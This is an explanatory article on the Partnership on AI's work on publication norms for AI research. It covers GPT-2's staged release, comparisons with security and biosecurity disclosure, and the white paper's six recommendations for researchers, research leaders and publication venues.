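# The Partnership on AI's work on publication norms and its six recommendations for responsible publication

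## How the initiative began, from GPT-2 to the 2021 white paper

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations. From 2019 it ran a project on publication norms in AI research, which are a research community's shared expectations about what to publish, when, in what form and with what accompanying information. The project's main product was *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper with six recommendations for individual researchers, research group leaders, and conferences and journals.

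PAI's project addressed, though not equally, two ideas that people who discuss risky research often confuse. One is withholding or delaying results that someone could misuse. The other is getting researchers to discuss the "downstream consequences" of their work, the white paper's term for its eventual effects on society, including accidents, misuse and unintended harms. Either can happen without the other, since a laboratory can withhold a model and explain very little, and an author can publish everything along with a frank page on how it might go wrong.

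### What PAI is

Five companies announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that they aimed to "advance public understanding" of AI and formulate best practices. According to the Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, Apple was also a founding company, and the organisation expanded in 2017, when six non-profit directors joined its board.

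According to the *Transparency and Governance* page of the Partnership on AI (PAI), its bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors. The founding companies initially supported PAI with multi-year grants. Its money now comes from philanthropic institutions and companies, and each for-profit member makes an annual charitable contribution. PAI treats its main corporate funding as general operating support so that a company cannot pay for a particular programme. Directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what any project concludes.

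Rival companies can talk at PAI because none of them owns it, but this also means PAI has no power over them. Members join by application, and PAI's rules cover who sits on the board and who pays, not what a member may publish, so PAI can only offer advice. Access Now, a digital-rights group that resigned from PAI in October 2020, wrote that it had not found that PAI changed the attitude of member companies.

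### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a few opening lines for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, although getting a good sample usually took several tries.

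OpenAI's plan for releasing GPT-2 drew more attention than the model itself. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of GPT-2. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter a model. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use large language models to "generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and it listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing as possible misuses.

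OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It expected this decision only to limit how many organisations would do so at first, which would give the field more time to talk. It wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and called it an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling whoever can fix a flaw before telling the public.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw the secrecy as a bid for media attention and thought it made the results harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start a norm, even if this model was not especially risky.

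In May 2019 OpenAI called its approach "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models gradually, weaker ones first, and assessing the effects after each step. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the schedule. OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter model in February, the 355-million model in May, the 774-million model in August and the full 1.5-billion model in November, nine months after the announcement. (OpenAI's earlier posts listed the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.) Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the models under agreements with OpenAI.

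Their findings gave mixed support for release. In the post that accompanied the full model, OpenAI reported a Cornell University survey in which people gave text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the larger model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also noted that larger language models had come out since August, and that it was completing its release schedule partly to give the field one full test case.

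The test case provided little evidence about whether the delay prevented harm. The absence of visible misuse is what one would expect if the delay worked, but also if GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The monitoring covered mainly public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups are much harder to observe.

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced a plan to publish a replica but dropped it after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model therefore depended on the goodwill of everyone able to train one, and any single group could undo it. Because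 a policy that one laboratory adopts alone is weak in this way, OpenAI had an obvious motive to look for a forum that included its competitors.

### The dinner of March 2019

In early March 2019, about three weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, PAI and OpenAI co-hosted a dinner for members of the AI community. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, later counted the dinner among the effects of OpenAI's efforts as a "norm entrepreneur". The fullest account is *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, which Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, three of the people involved, posted on 2 April.

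The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an advance that might have malicious applications. The package under review consisted of a research paper, code, training data and a final trained model. Groups considered breakthroughs in generating synthetic video, in finding software vulnerabilities automatically, and in models for conversation and reading comprehension. PAI's working group on the social and societal influences of AI ran the same exercise at its own meeting.

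Participants repeatedly asked how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, and whether anyone could separate the good uses from the bad. They doubted that one company's refusal to publish could keep a result from becoming public for more than a few months or years, since other laboratories might be close behind, so they talked more about delay than suppression. Some pointed out that press leaks can force a company to act before it is ready. Many thought the end of a project was too late to ask these questions. A technology is easier to shape during design, and a team that expects serious harm may do better not to start than to spend heavily and then withhold the result.

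After the dinner, PAI reported the results of a short survey of 20 AI researchers, a sample it called "unscientific". Some held that openness remains the best norm in almost all cases, others that a review before publication might be appropriate and useful, and others that researchers should share such work within trusted groups. There was consensus that if the field does restrict openness, it should standardise the norms and the terms of review rather than leave each organisation to design its own.

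A sample like this can show that all three positions had real supporters among researchers who were paying attention in spring 2019, but not how common each position was. Leibowicz and colleagues gave no figures for the camps and said only that each was "significant", and each of the 20 respondents amounts to five percentage points. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 22 points either side of a 50% result, and this sample was surely not random, since people who give up an evening to discuss publication risk probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The consensus also means less than it might seem to, because it is conditional. A firm believer in openness could agree to it simply to stop companies from inventing their own excuses for secrecy.

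### From a dinner to a project

In June 2019 OpenAI and PAI began a joint project on publication norms. OpenAI said they planned to work with a range of research organisations on questions scientists might ask themselves before publishing, and on frameworks for deciding whether to publish. In November Solaiman and colleagues wrote that several PAI members were already trialling processes based on the project. Their examples were the software company Salesforce, which had published a language model called CTRL, and Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon, which had taken advice from a PAI steering committee on a contest for detecting fake video. The contest seems only loosely related to deciding whether to publish a paper, so this is weak evidence of early adoption.

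PAI put its working material on a public project page, and much of it concerned ways to withhold research. It described delayed release (waiting until protections are in place), staged release, timed release (announcing a date in advance) and "evented" release (waiting for a trigger, such as a rival group coming close to the same result). Researchers could also treat the paper, data, model and code separately, or let people use a system through a controlled interface without revealing its workings. For researchers who feared losing credit during a delay, PAI suggested publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the paper that can later prove it existed when the hash was published.

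The same page held a draft list of questions for authors. Some were factual, such as how soon another group would make the discovery anyway. For others, authors were to imagine that a year later they regretted publishing, or regretted not publishing, and say what had happened.

PAI also listed ways good intentions could go wrong without coordination. A competitor might use one laboratory's delay to launch a similar system with no protections. A conference might reject a paper because its authors had held back data for safety reasons. A company might present ordinary commercial secrecy as responsibility. PAI added that in most cases the responsible course is probably to publish as openly as possible.

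The project then went looking for outside opinion. On 13 and 20 May 2020 PAI co-hosted two public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) contains six proposals:

- tools for publication decisions, such as benchmarks or outside expert panels, with a record of papers rejected as too risky
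- extra pages for negative results
- a network of peers to evaluate the risks and benefits of new models, imagining themselves in different social positions as they do so
- broader impact statements (passages on a paper's possible good and bad effects on society) at all conferences and journals
- publication of a project's expected results, including its social effects, before the work begins
- a peer-review process that demands more of riskier papers

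For peer review, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute went as far as sketching a formula. Each listed risk $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ for how dangerous its consequences could be, and each reviewer $j$ scores its likelihood $l_{ij}$ from 0 to 5. With $n$ reviewers, the paper's total is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i} w_i\, l_{ij}$$

If a paper scored above a fixed threshold, the venue could reject it, send it to another group of experts or publish it under stricter conditions. The institute admitted that the method might rate a dangerous model as low-risk. Adding up the scores is also a problem, because ten minor risks (weight 1, likelihood 3) total 30 and outrank one grave risk (weight 5, likelihood 5) at 25, unless the weights rise very steeply.

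The institute recorded three worries about stricter norms. They could constrain innovation, especially for newcomers in countries where AI research is young, who may not know the rules. They could also create a "black market" in which rejected work circulates out of reach of mainstream criticism. The last worry, which the institute called misplaced accountability, if anything favours stricter review. It concerned relying on public scrutiny to catch dangerous work, even though readers tend to be less suspicious of work that a respected journal has approved.

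The institute replied to the concern about a black market by arguing that researchers have little reason to use one, since they need reputable publications for their careers. That is plausible for a doctoral student but much less so for a company. OpenAI, for example, had announced GPT-2 on its own website, and the field took notice.

PAI's largest gathering with a public record was an online workshop on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that had begun requiring broader impact statements that year. Rosie Campbell of PAI organised it with Carolyn Ashurst of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Deborah Raji of Mozilla, Solon Barocas of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The programme covered how concern about harm should affect the way researchers choose, conduct, evaluate and publish their work (Ashurst,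 Campbell and colleagues, 2020, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*).

Release decisions had become one topic among several. The Partnership on AI's recap, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, lists six panels. One used language models as a case study in responsible publication, and its speakers included Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Bryan McCann, formerly of Salesforce. The others covered ethical oversight in peer review, harms from AI research, controversial applications, ways of anticipating risk, and the roles of funders, journals and companies. The organisers also accepted 15 papers.

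### The white paper

PAI published the white paper on 6 May 2021. Campbell led the project and the writing. PAI credits nine outside people with significant contributions. They came from Google, the software firm ServiceNow, Lancaster University, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and policy and civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. A larger group gave feedback, including staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft and all four of Campbell's co-organisers from the NeurIPS workshop. PAI added a disclaimer that the document does not represent the views of any specific member and that contributors do not necessarily speak for their employers.

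Two years of meetings had not produced agreement. PAI reported that some researchers still saw the consequences of their work as outside their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. It also reported that people who shared the goal of beneficial AI often disagreed strongly about how to balance openness against possible harm. PAI issued recommendations anyway because it thought AI research was moving too fast to wait, and it presented them as a first step that it expected to revise.

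The emphasis had changed a lot since the dinner, where the guests had to decide whether an imaginary company should release its results at all. In the white paper, PAI mostly asks researchers to disclose more about what their work contributes, what might follow from it, and how much computing power it used. PAI did not attribute the change to the split among researchers, but it would be a natural response, since a researcher from any of the three camps in the 2019 survey can write a page on consequences and still publish. PAI wrote that the responsible approach for most research is to publish as widely as possible. It reserved redaction and staged release for rare cases in which the risks outweigh the benefits of openness, and it acknowledged that such measures "arguably go against scientific norms of openness".

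## What was borrowed from computer security, and where the comparison fails

OpenAI borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from software security researchers. The practice, now usually called coordinated disclosure, works well for ordinary bugs because somebody owns the faulty software and can fix it. AI research often exposes a weakness that nobody owns, which causes most of the problems with the comparison.

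### How coordinated disclosure works

Manion (2018), in *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, described the process to a US Senate committee on behalf of the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University with 30 years' experience of such cases. It has five steps:

1. A researcher finds a flaw.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor (the company that makes the product) or to a coordinator such as the CERT centre.
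3. The vendor confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor writes and tests a patch while everyone involved keeps quiet. This agreed silence is the embargo.
5. The parties publish the flaw together with the patch, and users install it.

The fix comes before the public warning because a warning without a remedy gives attackers an advantage. Publication still has to follow, since many users must act before a patch protects them. Manion called the process "largely a solved problem" when it involves one researcher and one vendor, but unsolved when many vendors share a flaw.

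Meltdown and Spectre were shared flaws. They let attackers extract protected information from billions of processors, according to *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019). A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Running them early leaves traces in a small, fast memory called the cache, which an attacker can use to work out another program's data, such as passwords or encryption keys.

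Researchers reported the flaws in June 2017, and an embargo of about six months followed. The chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm cooperated despite being competitors. Most fixes also needed changes to operating systems, so companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple became involved too. Information began to become public in November, and full disclosure came on 3 January 2018, about a week earlier than planned.

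The disclosure surprised many organisations that had to defend their own systems. Nobody had involved the CERT centre beforehand, and Manion thought the vendors should have told the US government sooner. One early Windows patch let any user read the system's protected memory, and another stopped some computers with AMD chips from starting. Fully fixing most of the flaws requires newly designed chips.

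Manion still judged the process "reasonably successful". Its main difficulty was that telling each extra organisation in advance let it prepare but also added a possible leak, a trade-off that no procedure removes. PAI thought the episode relevant enough to AI to publish a case study on it, *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown* (2021). Even in this unusually messy case, though, the researchers knew which companies made the chips.

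### Three premises and a fake video

Anyone who wants to carry the practice over to AI research has to accept three premises:

- The laboratory can keep its result quiet for long enough to matter.
- Somebody can use that time to build defences.
- No rival will publish the same thing first.

After the 2019 dinner, Leibowicz and colleagues recommended thinking about delays in this way. They asked how much lead time defences would need, and whether a few central actors could put them in place. They warned that the analogy "is not exact", because very few security bugs are as widespread and structural as the arrival of synthetic video. PAI later made realistic fake video its standard example of where the comparison fails.

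Withholding information is the easiest part of the comparison to accept. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in a video in real time. Its inventors published the method but not their code, and three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. This suggests that a laboratory can delay easy use of a technique even after describing it publicly, though it doesn't prove that withholding the code made the difference, since building a product also takes engineers, who are scarce.

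Defence is much harder. As the Partnership on AI pointed out, the finder of a software bug usually knows whom to tell, but realistic fake video exploits "a feature of the human visual system", which nobody can patch. The laboratory could tell researchers who build fake-video detectors, but anyone can claim to be one. Checking their claims takes time and money, and turning people away invites accusations of gatekeeping. The laboratory may also have to reveal what it has built to find out who could help, and PAI thought that this knowledge might itself be dangerous.

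Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for the danger that research will point malicious people towards an idea they had not considered. But staying silent can also delay defences. Telephone companies, for instance, may not make caller numbers harder to fake until enough people worry about cloned voices.

Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, treats staged release as dependent on coordination between rivals. OpenAI achieved some coordination over GPT-2 by talking to the groups that had replicated it. Coordination would be harder for fake video if hobbyists and small companies could build similar systems, because no laboratory could talk to all of them.

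Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that researchers should not use a rival's likely publication as a reason to publish. They should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good question for someone drafting a shared norm, as PAI was. It helps much less in a laboratory that knows a competitor will publish next month, because withholding its own work will delay the release by only a month, whatever it wants the rest of the field to do.

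### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe mainly asked whether a piece of knowledge is more useful for causing harm or preventing it. International-relations scholars already used the term "offense-defense balance" for weapons, meaning how easy attack is compared with defence. Shevlane and Dafoe applied it to published research.

Attackers gain from a publication only if they could not have made the discovery themselves and are skilled enough to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe called this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a release. A new insight helps strong research groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train the model.

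Defenders gain more from publication when a remedy exists and spreads easily. Programmers can often patch software within weeks, and many computers then install the patch automatically. But in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only simple and complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI resemble the lock case because they exploit social habits. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People treat a familiar voice as proof of identity and would lose something useful if they stopped.

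Automatic detection of fakes is an alternative to changing people's habits, but it has limits. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to detect such text. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector can do the same, which is a reason not to give it to everyone. Even a good detector of cloned voices on the telephone might require surveillance of ordinary calls.

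Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They argued from the structure of the problem and a set of examples, so their work doesn't provide a percentage. They also left out the general benefits of open science, and said that their framework should be only one input to a decision.

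Their conclusion mattered because people had used the security analogy to argue for openness as well as for delay. Grover's makers defended its release with familiar security arguments, including that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders need to study the attack. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown University students who replicated GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for taking several. But the length of a software embargo depends on the time needed to write a patch, so when no patch is coming, the analogy gives no reason to prefer a delay of one month to one of nine.

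### PAI's release options

To address the lack of a vendor, PAI offered a list of options for partial release. It closely follows one by Ovadya and Whittlestone, who contributed to the project. PAI's list has four dimensions, which a laboratory can combine. The right-hand column applies each dimension to the fake-video case.

| Dimension | Options on PAI's list | A possible use for fake video |
|---|---|---|
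| Timing | Release in stages, on a set date or after an outside event, or set a date to reconsider | Announce that the code will follow in six months, so that video platforms have a deadline |
| Audience | Trusted collaborators, relevant experts, trusted media, or anyone who applies and passes a check | Give fake clips to known builders of detectors |
| Components | Treat insights, data, model and code separately, or offer only an interface | Outline the method and keep the model behind an interface that limits each user's output |
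| Terms of use | A licence, memorandum or contract | Allow research on detection and forbid passing the model on |

Ovadya and Whittlestone added safeguards specific to synthetic media, such as watermarks and proof that the person shown has consented. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, required users to say particular phrases, so that a recording of somebody else would not be enough to clone that person's voice.

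These measures make misuse less convenient, which reduces the number of people able to do it and delays misuse, but the Partnership on AI did not expect them to keep research away from malicious people permanently. A licence, for example, will not stop someone willing to break it. For fake video, the most promising choice is probably to give clips early to people who build detectors, because they can use the delay to work on defences without having the generator. The cautious options should also come first, since a laboratory can widen access later but can hardly recall a model that people have downloaded.

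The cryptographic hash that PAI suggested for authors who fear losing credit takes little work. The authors run the finished paper through a public mathematical function that turns any document into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the paper would produce a different string, and nobody can in practice recover the paper from the string. The authors publish the string at once and the paper when it is safe. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and confirm that this exact text existed on the earlier date. (PAI wrote of later releasing a "key", which would suit an encrypted paper. With a hash, the authors release the paper itself.)

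A hash proves only the date. It does not show that the results are correct, and no one can cite or build on the work until it is published. PAI therefore also sketched a route through peer review. Authors would warn reviewers that they might want to delay publication, and after acceptance they would ask the journal or conference to hold the paper until a set date. They could show employers a log of accepted but unpublished work. This would give young researchers something closer to normal credit, but each reviewer is another person who could leak the paper.

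### The case for openness

Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, argued that withholding GPT-2 harmed students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious groups from copying the work (VentureBeat, *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, 2019).

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated the cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but a small organisation trying to build defences might not. Howard also saw value in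 a few months' warning and did not take a side.

Shevlane and Dafoe replied to this kind of argument that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. The disagreement is about which misuse to fear. A cost of $100,000 would not stop state propagandists, but it would deter many spammers and petty fraudsters.

Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued for release on scientific grounds: other researchers need code and models to check extraordinary claims and build on them quickly, and if an influential laboratory stops sharing, others may follow. Zhang also argued that deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows about it. Photoshop did little damage to society, in Zhang's view, because everyone knows that photographs can be altered.

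The Photoshop argument is weaker than it looks, because general suspicion also harms people. Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that people had used claims that videos were fake to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia. Zhang did accept a short delay for especially risky deceptive technology if the laboratory committed to a date. This is close to PAI's timed release, so the two sides disagreed less than the argument over GPT-2 suggested.

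Some critics also doubted OpenAI's motive. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, called the decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt. Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, accepted that the concern might be sincere but saw no benefit in withholding the model, because dozens of laboratories could match it within a month or two. Lipton was right that others could match it, but none released a full-sized copy for at least six months.

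The Partnership on AI agreed with much of this. It called openness a fundamental scientific value, especially valuable for high-stakes research because it lets more people work on reducing harm. It proposed treating openness as a spectrum and keeping research as open as the risk allows. For difficult decisions, it suggested a pool of outside experts, including members of affected communities, who would sign confidentiality agreements so that companies need not fear leaks to competitors. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) likewise wanted established institutions to govern these decisions, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

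These replies deal reasonably well with lost replication, since vetted outsiders can still check a result, but they do much less about commercial secrecy. The Partnership on AI admitted in its white paper that it is difficult to tell legitimate caution from a company's wish to protect its intellectual property. In 2023, for example, OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training method of GPT-4. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quoted the company citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications", but an outsider cannot tell how much weight each reason carried.

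### What biosecurity adds

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has advised on such decisions in biology for years. Its best-known case concerned two papers on how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread between mammals. Richards's *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research* reported that 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary two-month pause in such work in January 2012 so that the world could discuss how to regulate and publish it.

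The board at first advised redacting parts of the research, but after seeing a revised manuscript it recommended publishing both papers in full. Richards reports in *Flu Review Criticized* that one board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, then criticised the process in a letter to the National Institutes of Health.

PAI examined the affair in another case study, *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020), and in the white paper it encouraged AI researchers to explore whether they need a similar board. But PAI also pointed out that the reversal left open whether anyone would have obeyed the original advice. A board can supply expertise that a single laboratory lacks, but the H5N1 case does not show that it can enforce secrecy. The H5N1 board also advises only one country, while researchers publish AI work all over the world.

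### Where the model does fit

Coordinated disclosure suits AI much better when the flaw is in a particular system that a company already offers to the public. If someone finds a way to make a chatbot reveal private data, its owner can change it for every user at once. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for the researchers who use them, and a way to pass reports on to every company affected. One trick may work on several companies' models, so reports need to reach all of them, as with the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws.

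## The six recommendations and the reasoning behind them

PAI could not rely on a vendor to fix the problems that AI research exposes, so it turned to the people who do and publish that research. It had to specify what it wanted them to consider, because researchers use words like "ethics" and "impact" to mean several different things.

### What PAI meant by downstream consequences

Downstream consequences are the eventual effects of research on society, and they usually arise when somebody applies the work. The Partnership on AI (PAI) included effects that are indirect or appear only much later. Because people may disagree about whether an effect is good, PAI called an effect negative only if people would widely regard it as an accident, misuse or other harm.

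PAI distinguished these consequences from three other aspects of responsible research. An imaginary team building a face-recognition system could go wrong in all four ways:

- **Research integrity** is honest and transparent reporting. The team makes up some of its test results.
- **Research ethics** concerns how a team carries out its study. The team trains the system on private photographs without consent.
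- **Research culture** is the working environment. The head of the laboratory pushes junior members to publish so fast that they burn out.
- **Downstream consequences** come from later use. A police force uses the finished system to track peaceful protesters.

The police could do the same with a system that a contented team had tested honestly and trained with everyone's consent, so good conduct in the laboratory does not prevent the last problem. A remedy for one problem can even worsen another. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods for protecting the privacy of people in a study could enable research whose later use invades the privacy of others.

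Vague terms had already caused confusion at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. Some authors took "broader impact" to mean benefits to society, roughly as the US National Science Foundation does when judging grant applications. Others thought the organisers wanted them to discuss only harms, and some covered all four subjects above.

### Why existing ethics boards were not enough

US universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect people who take part in studies. People had called for IRBs to oversee AI, but the Partnership on AI saw several obstacles. Much AI research is privately funded and so doesn't need IRB approval. Exemptions for second-hand data and quality assurance might cover much of the rest. Other countries run their boards differently, and extending the system to AI would take new regulation and a lot of money.

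The most basic obstacle is that, under US federal regulations (eCFR), an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board that approved the imaginary face-recognition study without asking about the police would be following these regulations.

IRBs have one advantage over conferences because they act before the research begins. But their record also suggests that consistent review is hard. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, cite several studies in which different boards reached very different decisions, even though a board's task is much narrower than predicting effects on society.

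### Researchers: report more, and talk about it

The first recommendation is that authors report three things in every paper, whether or not the venue requires them, starting with the paper's contribution and motivation. For risky work, the Partnership on AI (PAI) wanted authors to name legitimate uses and, where appropriate, possible protections. A paper on a face-swapping method might mention digital effects in films and point to algorithms that detect altered images. PAI did not require every project to have a socially useful application.

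PAI also recommended that authors discuss downstream consequences. It asked them to focus on what their own work newly makes possible and to cite other papers for the technology's general risks, since otherwise every paper on face recognition would include the same paragraph about surveillance.

The third item is the computing power the project used. This helps others reproduce the work and estimate its environmental impact, but PAI cared most about what it reveals about potential attackers. The cost of repeating a training run is roughly the number of processor-hours multiplied by the hourly rental price. Jeremy Howard had to guess the processor-hours for GPT-2. His guess of 80 processors for a month comes to 57,600 processor-hours, and a bill of $50,000 implies a price of about 87 cents an hour. If OpenAI had published the true number, anyone could have calculated the cost and updated it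 as prices fell. At half the price, a group with $25,000 could have trained the model.

Once a model's weights are public, its training cost is a poor guide to misuse, because adapting an existing model usually costs far less than training a new one. The Partnership on AI's project page, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, therefore has separate questions about the cost of training from scratch on other data and the cost of fine-tuning (giving a trained model further training). It also lists other things an attacker needs, such as technical ability, influence and access to data. Ashurst and colleagues wrote in 2022 that machine-learning venues did not typically require figures on computing power, and considered it an open question whether researchers should have to disclose them.

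The second recommendation is to make conversation about consequences a normal part of research. A researcher could hold a seminar on a current project, ask a supervisor what worries them about it, or work with someone from another discipline. PAI also suggested design fiction, the practice of inventing stories or imaginary products to explore how people might use a technology. One prompt on the project page is to ask how a science-fiction author would turn the research into a dystopia, and whether the story is plausible.

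Some researchers considered all this outside their job. The Partnership on AI replied that people fund AI research because of its possible effects, and that nobody knows more about AI research than the people who do it. But knowing how a model works is different from knowing how a society will use it. Prunkl and colleagues worried that asking computer scientists for social analysis could trivialise the subject, much as it would seem odd to ask ethicists whether an algorithm is computationally feasible. PAI answered that it did not expect a complete list of harms and thought researchers would get better with practice. This is reasonable if readers treat the statements as a first attempt, but it would not justify relying on them to decide whether something is safe.

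### Research leaders: ask early, and reward candour

The third recommendation is that research leaders review a project's consequences from the start. Many guests at the 2019 dinner had already thought that the end of a project was too late for this. The Partnership on AI gave examples of problems that an early review might have prevented. In 2016 Microsoft suspended its Twitter chatbot Tay within 24 hours of launch, after it picked up abusive language from users. MIT withdrew an image dataset whose labels contained slurs, and apologised.

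The review could be a formal approval process or a regular conversation, with more scrutiny for high-stakes work. PAI suggested bringing a social scientist onto the team, consulting communities that the technology might harm, and holding sessions where some people think of misuses and others think of remedies. It also wanted groups to publish how their reviews work, because companies that had them rarely gave details.

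Researchers who are asked early about the effects of their work may still not know how to answer. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their projects when they applied for a grant. None addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. The applicants who did better had involved specialists from other fields. This supports PAI's advice about social scientists more than its hope that practice will be enough.

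The fourth recommendation is to commend researchers who identify negative consequences. Researchers may keep quiet about them because they fear losing funding, having a paper rejected, provoking a public backlash or letting a rival publish first during a long review. Leaders can offset some of these fears by praising researchers who speak up in public, which takes almost no effort.

Praise will be less effective when the risk comes from the employer's main business. PAI conceded that companies might draw attention to minor problems to distract from risks in their core products. It suggested that authors could disclose who funded a paper and what edits their company made to it, but it had no plan for enforcing disclosure of the edits.

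### Conferences and journals: two separate reviews

Conferences and journals can require things that PAI can only suggest, because researchers need publications to get jobs and grants. The fifth recommendation is that reviewers judge how well authors have engaged with downstream consequences, much as they already do with earlier literature. Reviewers would look at the breadth, depth, relevance and citations of the discussion, and would count a poor one against the paper. Authors might discuss the consequences in a separate statement, in supplementary material or in the main text.

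The idea came from *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox et al., 2021), a proposal first posted in 2018. It called on reviewers to insist that authors rigorously consider all reasonable effects of their work, good and bad. As a first test of "reasonable", it suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply, but it leaves out harms that journalists haven't noticed yet, which may be the most important ones with new technology.

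The sixth recommendation is a second, separate review for papers that may be too risky to publish as they stand. The Partnership on AI wanted experts from several disciplines to conduct it, because assessing a danger takes different skills from assessing a proof or an experiment. If a paper was otherwise good enough to accept, the experts would look for a way to publish it, for instance by redacting details, using staged release or giving the code only to vetted people.

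PAI used a 2020 dispute to explain why publishers need clear policies. After a university announced that Springer would publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces, many researchers signed an open letter against it. Springer replied that it had only been considering the paper and had rejected it. The case shows that a publisher can lose public trust even over a paper it rejected, which is a reason to explain in advance how it handles such submissions.

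### Proportionality and the face-recognition problem

PAI's rule of thumb was that original reflection should be proportional to the research's contribution. An author reporting a small advance could write a short statement and cite a fuller discussion elsewhere, while a breakthrough would need much more original reflection. This saves effort and keeps many papers from repeating the same warnings.

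The rule works badly when a small technical gain has a large practical effect. Suppose a city's cameras compare a million passers-by a day with a list of wanted people. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the police get 1,000 false alarms a day, too many to follow up. A newly published method cuts the error rate to 0.01%, leaving 100 false alarms, which a small team can check. Accuracy on innocent passers-by has risen by only 0.09 percentage points, from 99.9% to 99.99%, but mass surveillance has become practical.

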